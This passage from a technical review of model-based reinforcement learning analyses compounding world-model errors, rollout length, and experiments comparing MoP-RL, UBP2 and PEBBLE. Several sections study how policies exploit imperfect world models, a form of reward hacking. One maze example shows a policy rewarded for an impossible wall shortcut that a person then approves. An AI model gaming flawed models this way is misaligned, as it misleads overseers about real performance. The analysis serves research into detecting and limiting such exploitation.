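This sum overstates the problem for long rollouts. With *e* = 0.01, it exceeds the largest possible return once *H* passes 201. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to double counting, since probability that has already gone astray cannot go astray again. They track the overlap instead, which is the share of probability on which the real and imagined states still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of it, so at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*t*</sup> is left after *t* steps. Adding up what has been lost gives a limit of

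$$H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

which is 1.8 at *H* = 20 and 36.6 at *H* = 100, and never exceeds *H*.

Some environments reach this limit. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it spends upright, has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and cannot get up again. A world model trained on data without falls predicts a return of 100 over 100 steps, but the real average is 63.4. If the robot could always get up on the next step, the prediction would be too high by only about 1.

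A program that picks the best policy according to its world model can lose up to twice the limit, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy it picks and underestimate the value of the one it should have picked. At *H* = 100 and *e* = 0.01, that is 73 out of 100. Errors in the reward model are milder in this respect because they do not compound. A reward model that is off by at most 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the error over 100 steps, compared with 36.6 for a world model with *e* = 0.01.

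All these bounds share a weak point: they assume that *e* holds for every state and action. Training keeps the average error low on the data but does not guarantee low error elsewhere. Total variation is also a harsh measure for machines that move smoothly. If the true next position is certain and the world model predicts, with equal certainty, a position one millimetre away, *e* is 1, the same as for a prediction a kilometre off.

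For such machines it matters more whether the physics magnifies a small gap or shrinks it. If each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, one millimetre becomes 117 after 50 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, the gap almost disappears. The same one-step error may therefore be harmless on one robot and ruinous on another. Consistent with this, Lambert and Pister (2022) found in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of long-range errors. They used simulated and real-world data, and varied the system, the data collection and the training of the model.

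### Short imagined rollouts

The usual way to limit compounding error is to keep imagined rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) builds an algorithm around this idea, called Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). The program collects real steps and trains an ensemble of world models on them. It then picks random states from its stored real experience, generates *k* imagined steps from each with the current policy, and trains the policy on those steps with soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm that PEBBLE also uses. Many short rollouts from real states replace a few long ones from the start of the task. With *e* = 0.01, five imagined steps accumulate an error of at most 0.1. The policy can still pursue distant rewards because a learned value function estimates the total reward after the rollout ends.

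Janner and colleagues' first bound for these short rollouts is best at *k* = 0, which means not using the world model at all. The bound assumes that predictions get worse at close to the worst-case rate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Janner and colleagues then measured the actual rate and found that world models trained on more data lost less accuracy under new policies. With the measured rate in the bound, some positive *k* can be best, so the case for short rollouts rests partly on measurement.

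In tests with ordinary numerical rewards, MBPO performed as well on a simulated four-legged robot after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also gave soft actor-critic as many policy updates per step as MBPO, but no imagined data. It still did not match MBPO, so the extra updates alone did not explain the gain. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

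They also looked for model exploitation by comparing the hopper policy's returns in the world model with its real returns. The two were highly correlated. On the other tasks, the world model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation produces overestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a planner with a short horizon, also reports small gaps between predicted and actual returns, though only for one task and three training runs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still describes exploitation as a central concern of the field and short rollouts as a common remedy.

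Short rollouts do not protect against every fault in a world model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on two sets of simulated control tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO did well on the set that Janner and colleagues had used, but on seven of the fifteen tasks in the other set, the DeepMind Control Suite, it did no better than a random policy. MBPO without its imagined data is soft actor-critic, so the paper attributes the failures to that data.

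These rollouts were one step long, so compounding errors cannot explain the failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found two causes. MBPO uses one network to predict both the next state and the reward, and where the two had very different scales, the network failed to learn the reward and predicted rewards near zero. The network also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made its predictions much noisier on these tasks. Fixing only one fault was not enough, but with both fixed, MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks. Two later variants that filter or penalise uncertain predictions failed in the same way until they were given the same fixes.

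A preference-based system that trains a separate reward model on comparisons should avoid the clash of scales, but the noisy predictions could still harm its performance. More generally, measuring uncertainty does not make up for a badly built world model.

### When longer rollouts do better

Short rollouts also have a drawback, because they rely more on the value function. With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step rollout leaves 95% of the weight on the value estimate at its end, while a 200-step rollout leaves 13%. When a program learns from logged data, that estimate tends to be too high for actions the logs do not contain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets imagined rollouts run until the ensemble's disagreement crosses a threshold, typically after 64 to 512 steps. The method was competitive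 with the leading pessimistic methods over 33 datasets and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values. The method also depends on a change to the world model's network that limits compounding errors, and on a policy with a long memory, so lengthening MBPO's rollouts alone would probably not give the same results.

Planners also have a simpler reason to use longer rollouts, because a five-step rollout cannot reach a target twenty steps away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, of the factors it tested, only longer rollouts let a planner reach targets more than ten steps away, and that they also improved control when the planner replanned along the way. *WIMLE* (2026) presents a method in the same family as MBPO that sets the rollout length for each task, from one or two steps for easy tasks to eight for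 hard ones. It stops at eight partly to save computation, although training on one difficult task stayed stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps.

So the right rollout length depends on the task, the quality of the world model and what takes over when the rollout ends. The worst-case bound accounts only for the quality of the world model.

### A formal definition of exploitation

The bounds so far limit the gap between a policy's predicted and real return. But as in the earlier example with two actions, an error does harm only if it makes the program rank its options wrongly.

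Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition on this. Write *J*<sub>T</sub>(π) for the return of policy π under the true dynamics *T*, and *J*<sub>T̂</sub>(π) for its return in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

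In the two-action example, "always take A" and "always take B" are such a pair, because A looked better in the world model but B was better in reality.

The definition is broader than the everyday meaning of exploitation. It includes reversals as small as a millionth of a point and pairs of policies that no training run would produce.

The new paper adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which a policy does well on a stand-in reward and badly on the intended one. It keeps the same two inequalities but compares two sets of dynamics instead of two reward functions. The paper proves that the connection runs in one direction. If the world model ranks two policies wrongly, there is a reward that produces the same wrong ranking under the true dynamics. That reward is the difference between how often the two policies visit each state and action in the real environment,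 with later visits discounted.

The converse is false. Suppose the reward depends only on which action the program takes, and each policy always repeats one action. Then what happens after an action doesn't affect the reward, so no error in the world model can change how the policies are ranked, though an error in the reward function easily can.

When a program learns both a reward model and a world model from data, an error in either may explain why the policy that looked best in training fails in reality. The wrong ranking of policies is not enough to tell which model caused the failure.

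### Why exploitation is nearly unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves, as its main theorem, that every imperfect world model is exploitable, with two exceptions, if the available policies include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. The exceptions are world models that rank all the available policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all those policies earn the same return, either in the world model or in reality.

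The proof compares, at each policy, the direction of change that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the world model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order. The world model can avoid such errors throughout a neighbourhood of policies only if the two directions agree at every policy in it. In a finite environment, returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement throughout the neighbourhood implies agreement everywhere. The two rankings are then identical.

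The theorem still applies when the program is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem proves that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the error will lower the real return by much. For example, if there are only two quantities to adjust and the real and modelled slopes differ in direction by one degree, reality and the world model disagree only about changes that fall within two one-degree ranges on opposite sides of the circle. A program that follows the world model's slope will still improve the real return at almost the full rate.

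The theorem also covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. It requires an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. Real policies often fall outside the theorem because their neural networks have fewer adjustable parameters than the environment has independent action probabilities. Such a network cannot represent all the neighbours of any policy. Most networks that act on camera images have too few parameters to do so. They may well be exploitable too, but this theorem does not prove it.

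Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a finite list of policies and under mild conditions, there is always a stand-in reward that is safe without being equivalent to the true one. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues repaired a small gap in that result and showed by a counterexample that the same conditions do not guarantee a world model that is safe without being equivalent to the true one. The counterexample is rather benign, although they present it as bad news about exploitation. It has two states and three policies, and it lacks a safe alternative to the true ranking only because every possible world model ranks the policies correctly.

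As stated, the theorem applies to any two ways of assigning returns to policies, so it should also cover a system in which the reward model and the world model are both wrong. This is the normal case in preference-based learning, but the paper spells out only the cases where one of them is wrong.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals are nearly inevitable, so it is more useful to ask how large they can get. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues call a world model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′, π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the world model. They then use Lobel and Parr's bound to work out how far ahead a program can plan without the world model becoming ε-exploitable.

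With discounting, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives 10 steps and γ = 0.99 gives 100. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a one-step error of at most *e*, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

With *e* = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps with the same tolerance would require an *e* of about 0.0001. If *e* stays at 0.01, only reversals larger than about 50, half the highest possible return, are ruled out at a horizon of 100. The square root of ε/*e* is a rougher rule that is easier to remember, and it gives 10 steps in the first case.

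No formula that uses only *e* and the horizon can give a tighter limit, because some pairs of environments reach this one exactly. Typical cases can fall far below it. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, where returns cannot exceed 10, the formula limited reversals to 8.8 for one wrong world model and 8.5 for another, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, respectively. The world model with the smaller one-step error had the larger reversal, so even the worst one-step error is a poor guide to the size of the reversal.

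The formula requires the worst error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure without knowing the true dynamics. Lowering γ to stay within the safe horizon also changes the task, because later rewards then count for less. A delivery robot with an effective horizon of 11 steps may rank its policies reliably but give little weight to reaching a destination 50 steps away.

### When a comparison rewards the error

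Everything so far applies to any reinforcement learning with a world model, but preference-based learning adds another risk when people compare imagined rollouts. In the maze example of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, an impossible shortcut through the wall takes three steps and the way round takes seven. If every step has a reward of -1, then under the Bradley-Terry model a person judging how well each route does the task will choose the shortcut 98% of the time.

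The person's answer is sensible, since a three-step route would be better if it existed. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the two routes' total predicted rewards, so the reward model can fit the answer by assigning reward to anything that distinguishes the shortcut, including the step into the wall. Training in the world model then encourages the policy to take that step, because the world model predicts that it works and the reward model rewards it. This policy generates the next imagined rollouts, so the person will probably see more wall crossings and approve of them too.

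This cannot happen in PEBBLE, because every clip shows real behaviour. With a world model, the loop can end once the policy acts in the real environment and hits the wall, but the reward model may keep giving higher reward to the squares beside the wall until new comparisons correct it. If training uses only logged data, nothing corrects either model.

The maze is only an illustration. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not measure how often people prefer an impossible shortcut, and some people would surely object to a robot that walks through walls, whatever question they were asked. The risk is probably greater for subtler errors, such as a robot arm that grips slightly better in the world model than in reality.

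### Asking which rollout is more realistic

RENEW, the method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose, avoids this risk by training the world model on comparisons of realism. For each rollout, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the world model gives to its transitions:

$$\ell = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

With these sums in place of total reward, the predicted chance of choosing rollout 1 is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(ℓ₁−ℓ₂)</sup>).

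For single transitions, this reduces to a ratio. Suppose a robot tries to move into a wall, and the world model assigns a probability of 0.8 to passing through and 0.2 to staying put. The predicted chance that a person will call staying put more realistic is then only 20%. If the person does so, the loss is 1.61, and training shifts probability from passing through to staying put. An observed transition would provide more information, because it identifies the actual next state among all possible ones, whereas the comparison covers only two.

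The earlier figure of a million realism comparisons against 1,000 observed transitions comes from four small puzzle games, for which Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch. A synthetic labeller chose whichever prediction was closer to the true next state. They report comparable error from the two kinds of data, but the results varied by game. Errors were about equal on the box-pushing game Sokoban and the number game 2048, while on a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle the model trained on comparisons had about one-sixtieth of the error of the model trained on transitions. The ratio of a thousand comparisons to one transition therefore reflects the two budgets they chose, and doesn't measure how many comparisons are needed to replace a transition. Still, the ratio is large enough that anyone who can collect more transitions probably should.

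When more transitions are dangerous or impossible to get, such as near-crashes in driving, the aim is to repair an existing world model with far fewer labels. To use labels where they should help most, RENEW measures how much an ensemble of three world models disagrees about each state, starts imagined transitions more often from states with high disagreement, and measures again after each round of training. In practice, each comparison covers a single transition, because longer rollouts accumulate errors and make the answers less informative.

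In the repair experiment, each world model in the ensemble first trained on 500 transitions from a maze, then on 1,600 realism labels. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform queries | Queries aimed at uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

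On the 10×10 maze, the share of wrong predictions fell from 12.4% to 6.8% with uniform queries and to 2.8% with aimed queries. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting ten steps in a row without a mistake would rise from 27% to 49% and 75%, respectively. The benefit of aiming shrinks as the mazes grow, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in the two largest. The 1,600 labels correspond to about 530 questions, because each question asked for the most realistic of four candidates and the answer counted as three labels.

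The experiment had no comparison group that simply received more transitions. In the earlier test, 1,000 transitions were enough for a nearly perfect model of a 10×10 maze, so another 500 transitions might have done as well as the labels.

Aiming the queries also preserved the world model's existing accuracy. With 100,000 labels on Sokoban, uniform queries raised a pretrained world model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while aimed queries lowered it to 0.026. On a 3×3 sliding puzzle, aiming halved the remaining error.

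However, aiming the queries did not help everywhere. On two classic control tasks with continuous states, a car in a valley and a two-link pendulum, uniform queries gave lower error when each question offered two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that uniform queries already cover such small problems well, and that ensemble disagreement is a noisier guide when states are continuous. When each question offered eight candidates, which left far fewer training updates for the same number of labels, aimed queries did clearly better on the pendulum.

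All the labels in these experiments were synthetic and noise-free. The argument for using human labels relies on other work, including a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably spotted physical violations in generated video. But spotting an object that vanishes is much easier than choosing between two nearly identical positions of a pendulum, and the continuous tasks would require many choices of the second kind.

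Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not use any repaired world model to train a policy or to plan. They report lower prediction error and lower ensemble disagreement, and infer that there is less to exploit. This inference is reasonable but untested, and the safe-horizon formula cannot replace a test. If the world model is confidently wrong about even one transition, *e* is close to 1, and the formula guarantees little beyond planning one step ahead. Average accuracy can also mislead in a maze, because a planner searching for the shortest route can exploit a single well-placed gap that the model still wrongly predicts in a wall.

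## Simulation experiments that plan in a learned world model

Theory does not settle whether a planner with an imperfect world model still beats a model-free method in practice. The most direct tests so far evaluate two methods, MoP-RL (Liu and colleagues, 2023) and UBP2. Both plan with a world model and a reward model learned from comparisons. MoP-RL trains its world model in advance and then keeps it fixed, whereas UBP2 trains its world model from scratch and keeps updating it throughout.

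### How MoP-RL works

1. The program explores without any feedback and records what each action leads to. In the simplest maze it acts at random. On harder tasks, random actions would cover too little, so a policy trains on a novelty reward called random network distillation. One network tries to predict the output of another, which has fixed random weights. It predicts badly in states it has rarely trained on, so its error can serve as the reward.
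2. The world model trains on these records to predict how each action changes the state. For camera images, a video prediction model takes its place.
3. If someone has provided demonstrations, the program pre-trains the reward model on comparisons that it generates itself.
4. The program then acts in the real environment, planning every action with the world model and the current reward model.
5. Once per episode, it saves some of the planner's candidate rollouts and picks the most informative pairs for a person to compare. At regular intervals the reward model trains on all the answers so far.

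The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and scores each by its predicted rewards plus a novelty bonus. It then resets the distribution to the mean and spread of the highest-scoring few, called the elites, and draws again. After several rounds, the program executes the first action of the final mean sequence.

MoP-RL builds its preference questions from the many imagined rollouts that this search would otherwise discard. The candidates in the last round are nearly identical, so a person would struggle to choose between them. The program therefore saves elites from the last round and rejected candidates from earlier rounds. It does this at a random moment in each episode so that the questions start from different states.

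To choose among the pairs, it estimates how much an answer would reveal about the reward. Suppose an ensemble of *M* reward models gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>M</sub> that the person prefers the first rollout, with average *p̄*. The expected information is

$$I = \mathrm{Ent}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Ent}(p_m)$$

where Ent is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits when the answer is certain. If every reward model gives 50%, the answer is unpredictable but carries no information, because no model would be proved wrong. If half of them give 95% and half give 5%, the average is again 50%, but the answer is now worth 0.71 bits.

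To pre-train the reward model, the program imitates the demonstrations but has probability ε of replacing each action with a random one. Of two imagined rollouts from the same state, it labels the one with the smaller ε as better, and it labels a real demonstration as better than any imagined rollout. These labels only have to give the reward model a rough start before the person's answers refine it.

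The published algorithm doesn't update the world model after step 2, so the real steps it keeps taking don't correct the model's predictions. The risk that Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe, of a person approving an impossible shortcut, therefore applies fully to MoP-RL. It generates its questions by searching for the highest predicted reward, which is an effective way to find such shortcuts. The synthetic labeller in the maze experiments prefers rollouts that reach the far right wall and then the top-right corner, so it would presumably approve of one that passed through an inner wall on the way.

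### MoP-RL against PEBBLE

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE on three simulated tasks. In two of them, the program has to reach a corner of a maze. It observes its coordinates in the low-dimensional maze and a picture in the image maze. In the assistive task, a robot arm has to find an itch on a person's arm and press on it gently. Both methods received the same number of comparisons from a labeller that skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards and never made mistakes.

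The table includes the exploration that each method did before the first comparison. For PEBBLE it shows the largest run on each task.

| Task and comparisons | Method | Exploration rollouts | Later rollouts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional maze, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 1,018 | 100% success |
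| Image maze, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 69% success |
| Assistive task, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | reward of −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | reward of −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs significantly fewer environment steps, which is true if exploration is excluded. In the low-dimensional maze, it needed 30 rollouts after exploration, compared with 200 for PEBBLE. With exploration included, MoP-RL used almost three times as many rollouts as PEBBLE on that task and ten times as many on the assistive task. It used fewer in total only in the image maze.

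The image maze is also the only task on which PEBBLE failed completely, scoring 0% with both 2,000 and 5,000 exploration rollouts. Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images, because its inventors had tested reward learning only on compact descriptions of the state. The result favours MoP-RL but doesn't show how much more efficient it is, because the adapted PEBBLE never succeeded. A later model-free method designed for images might have done much better.

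On the assistive task, MoP-RL ended with the better policy, but PEBBLE had only 100 rollouts after exploration and 2,258 fewer in total. The experiment doesn't show whether PEBBLE, given the same total, would have caught up or levelled off.

All of these figures come from small samples. Each success rate is based on 16 test rollouts, so the 25% and 69% in the image maze are 4 and 11 successes. The assistive rewards are averages over four rollouts. The results tables also omit the spread across separate training runs, which in reinforcement learning is often larger than the spread across test rollouts.

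Liu and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip, after 5,000 exploration rollouts. They show one successful flip and do not compare their method with another. This result shows that a planner can produce a backflip from comparisons of imagined rollouts, though PEBBLE had already learned one from 50 human comparisons.

### How many users must share the world model

The argument for leaving exploration out of the rollout count is that many users can share it. With the maze figures, MoP-RL needs 1,000 + 30*n* rollouts for *n* users, while PEBBLE needs 350*n* if it repeats everything for each user. MoP-RL therefore needs fewer rollouts once there are at least four users (1,120 against 1,400 for four).

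But PEBBLE's exploration doesn't use feedback either, so its users could share it too. PEBBLE would then need 150 + 200*n* rollouts for *n* users. The two methods would tie at five users, with 1,150 rollouts each, and MoP-RL would need fewer from six users on. With two demonstrations per user, MoP-RL would already need fewer at five.

The same calculation for the assistive task gives 11 users if PEBBLE repeats its exploration and 26 if it doesn't. These numbers are probably too high, because PEBBLE would need more rollouts per user to match MoP-RL's reward, if it could match it at all.

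A commercial robot can easily reach a few users, though a research prototype may not. Liu and colleagues didn't run an experiment with several users, so sharing one world model among them is untested. The shared model has to be accurate in any situation that any user's preferences might lead to. If the robot never pressed hard on the arm during exploration, the model may be useless for someone who wants a firm scratch, and the program would have to explore again.

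### UBP2 and its planning score

UBP2 avoids the accounting problem because it has no separate exploration phase, so every environment step it takes counts towards its results. Nabail and colleagues describe it as the first model-based method to learn the reward without earlier data or a pre-trained world model. Dueling Posterior Sampling had already done this in environments with only a few states, so the claim holds only for larger problems.

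The method from Nabail and colleagues builds on TD-MPC2, an algorithm for numerical rewards that learns a world model of compact features and plans with it. The new method replaces the numerical reward with a reward model trained on comparisons, and uses an ensemble for each learned component. Much like PEBBLE, it recomputes the rewards for past steps with the current reward model whenever it trains the value function.

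While comparisons are still coming in, the planner looks for the sequence of *H* actions with the highest expected score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\Big(\bar r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\Big) + \gamma^H\Big(\bar q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\Big)$$

Here *r̄*<sub>t</sub> is the ensemble's average predicted reward at step *t*, and *q̄*<sub>H</sub> is its average estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value function. The bonus for uncertain dynamics draws the arm towards situations where the world models' predictions still differ, such as first contact with a door handle. The bonus for uncertain value has a similar effect for events after the plan ends.

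The λ weights adjust automatically during training. If the current policy picks more uncertain actions than a slow-moving average of its past versions, the corresponding weight falls, and if it picks less uncertain ones, the weight rises.

UBP2 also chooses its questions optimistically. It takes pairs of ten-step segments from real behaviour, and each reward model estimates the probability that the first segment is better. UBP2 scores each pair by the average of these probabilities plus their standard deviation, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller.

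This rule can favour questions with nearly certain answers. If every reward model gives one answer a 97% probability, the pair scores 0.97. If half give it 30% and half give it 70%, the pair scores only 0.7, although the answer would be more informative. MoP-RL's rule would rank the second pair higher. Optimistic selection still did well in the tests, perhaps because it keeps the best behaviour so far among the questions, but the experiments don't isolate a reason.

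### Results on ten manipulation tasks

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open drawers and press buttons. They compared it with MBP, the same system without the uncertainty bonuses or the optimistic choice of questions, and with two model-free methods that extend PEBBLE. RUNE is optimistic about the reward because it adds a bonus for actions on which several reward models disagree. MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) adjusts the reward model according to how well the value function trained on it performs.

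Each method took a million environment steps. The scores below are success rates in per cent, averaged over all of training and over runs, after discarding the best and worst quarters, so a method scores higher if it learns earlier. If success jumped from 0% to 100% at once, a 10-point lead would mean jumping 100,000 steps sooner.

| Task | UBP2 | MBP | MRN | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 97.8 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.5 |
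| Window Close | 93.1 | 74.7 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Handle Press | 93.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Coffee Button | 86.2 | 75.3 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| Faucet Open | 89.5 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Door Open | 70.7 | 61.5 | 48.2 | 41.7 |
| Door Unlock | 85.8 | 85.2 | 65.6 | 56.1 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 1.1 | 28.3 | 35.5 |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 43.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Hammer | 29.9 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Average | 76.1 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

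On average, MBP, the world model without optimism, is only 1 point ahead of MRN and 1.8 points ahead of RUNE, both of which are model-free. It beats both methods on seven of the ten tasks but almost completely fails on Sweep Into. Without that task, it leads MRN by about 4 points and RUNE by about 6. A world model therefore usually helped a little even without optimism, but it was less dependable.

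Optimism adds 13.4 points to MBP's average. Just over half of the gain comes from Sweep Into and Drawer Open, where MBP did badly and UBP2 scored 35 and 34 points higher. On Door Unlock and Door Close, MBP was already close to UBP2. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if optimism mainly keeps the program from getting stuck before it finds anything worth comparing. The difference between UBP2 and MBP was statistically significant on six tasks.

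MBP resembles MoP-RL, as Nabail and colleagues point out, but it lacks MoP-RL's novelty bonus, imagined questions and demonstrations. MBP's lead is narrow when every step is counted, which is consistent with the recount of Liu and colleagues' results, where most of the advantage disappeared once exploration was included.

### Where the gain comes from

Nabail and colleagues also removed the optimistic parts of UBP2 one at a time, with five runs per task.

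| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 | |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5 | −0.6 |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3 | −1.8 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 | −6.3 |
| Without optimistic questions | 69.3 | −6.8 |
| Without any of these (MBP) | 62.6 | −13.5 |

The bonus for uncertain rewards, the idea behind RUNE, made almost no difference here. Without it, the score on Door Open rose from 70.7 to 84.5. The bonus for uncertain dynamics mattered much more, and it needs a learned world model because it measures disagreement between world models. A model-free method could use random network distillation for a similar purpose, but the experiments don't include such a baseline.

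The choice of questions mattered about as much. Choosing them optimistically requires only an ensemble of reward models and a memory of real behaviour, both of which PEBBLE has. RUNE and MRN could have used the same rule, which would have made the comparison fairer. Some of UBP2's lead over them may therefore not come from its world model. But UBP2 without optimistic questions still scored 69.3, more than 7 points above either model-free method.

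The rule for choosing questions can greatly change the score on a single task. According to figures on the Nabail and colleagues project page, the program scored 74.1 on Door Open with optimistic questions, 45.5 when it picked the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, and 0.1 when it picked the pairs with the least predictable answers. On Drawer Open, the scores were 78.2, 75.2 and 42.0, in the same order. A comparison of two methods that use different selection rules is therefore also partly a comparison of those rules.

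Differences of a point or two in these tables mean little, because each task has only five runs and the standard error at the end of training is often 10 to 20 points on the harder tasks. The experiments also lack a version of UBP2 with the same networks and value learning but no planner. MBP differs from MRN and RUNE in its base algorithm as well as in having a world model, so even its small lead could come from either difference or both.

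Every method received the same number of comparisons on a given task, from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering. The main results therefore measure how quickly each method learns from steps, given equal feedback. UBP2 still performed well on two tasks when Nabail and colleagues gave it fewer comparisons, but this alone doesn't show how many a model-free method would have needed to match it.

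*On Training in Imagination* (ArXivIQ, 2026) summarises a theoretical and experimental paper by Timor and colleagues on how best to divide a budget between the two kinds of data. They split the error in predicted return into a part from the dynamics and a part from the reward, assume that each part shrinks as a power of the amount of data, and derive the best way to divide the budget.

Suppose both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, and are equal when the number of comparisons equals the number of steps. If one comparison costs as much as 1,000 steps, the cheapest way to reach a given total error is to collect 100 steps per comparison. The Meta-World experiments used between 100 and 2,000 steps per comparison, but Nabail and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers and didn't optimise the ratio.

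### The planning horizon and its cost

Model-free methods have no planning horizon to set, whereas UBP2 has one that needs tuning. Nabail and colleagues set *H* to 11 on three tasks and to 7 on the other seven. The project page reports these scores for the three tasks:

| Horizon | Coffee Button | Door Open | Door Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| 11 | 88.8 | 79.3 | 86.5 |
| 15 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 74.1 |

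Lengthening the planning horizon from 7 to 11 improved results on all three tasks, but lengthening it further to 15 worsened them on two. On five other tasks, a horizon of 11 did worse than 7. The losses were small on Door Close and Window Close, but Handle Press fell from 93.4 to 86.1, Drawer Open from 77.7 to 71.5, and Sweep Into from 36.4 to 15.0. Compounding errors could explain these losses, but so could the difficulty of searching over longer sequences, and the experiments don't separate the two.

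Tuning the horizon doesn't account for UBP2's lead. Substituting the three scores at horizon 7 for the corresponding main results lowers the average from 76.1 to about 74.5, and substituting the five scores at horizon 11 instead lowers it to about 72.3. Both averages are rough because the sets of runs differ, but they are well above 62.6. A developer with a real robot would still have to run the steps needed to find the right horizon, which the million steps per run don't include.

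Planning also takes far more computation per step than PEBBLE, which needs only a single pass through its policy network. The planner refines its plan six times, with 512 candidates each time. Before each action, it therefore needs about 21,500 one-step predictions from each world model for a horizon of 7, and about 33,800 for a horizon of 11.

At the stated question rate, UBP2 uses up its comparisons and switches to its learned policy after about 100,000 steps on the quickest task and 520,000 on the slowest. On Drawer Open, each world model makes around 11 billion predictions before the switch. Nabail and colleagues ran the experiments on slices of A100 and H100 graphics processors, so this much computation is manageable in simulation, where the environment can be paused during planning. With a physical arm, the planner has to finish each plan before the next movement is due.

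### Camera images and larger world models

In the Meta-World experiments, the program received compact measurements of the arm and objects. Nabail and colleagues also ran two simulated locomotion tasks from images, which a pre-trained network turned into features. On Walker Walk, both model-based versions, UBP2 and MBP, beat the model-free methods and did about equally well, so optimism brought no clear benefit. On Cheetah Run, the model-free methods beat both, although UBP2 did better than MBP.

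Planning in a learned world model clearly didn't help on Cheetah Run. In the image maze, by contrast, MoP-RL succeeded and PEBBLE failed. With so few image tasks, and different baselines on each, it is hard to tell whether world models have an advantage on image tasks.

*PRISM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this approach. World-model methods such as the Dreamer family, which trains policies on imagined rollouts, usually assume that the program can observe the true reward. Preference-based learning needs only consistent judgements about which behaviour is better, so predicting the future in detail may be more than it needs. PRISM therefore has a model reason in words about future consequences and rank the options itself, without predicting exact next states.

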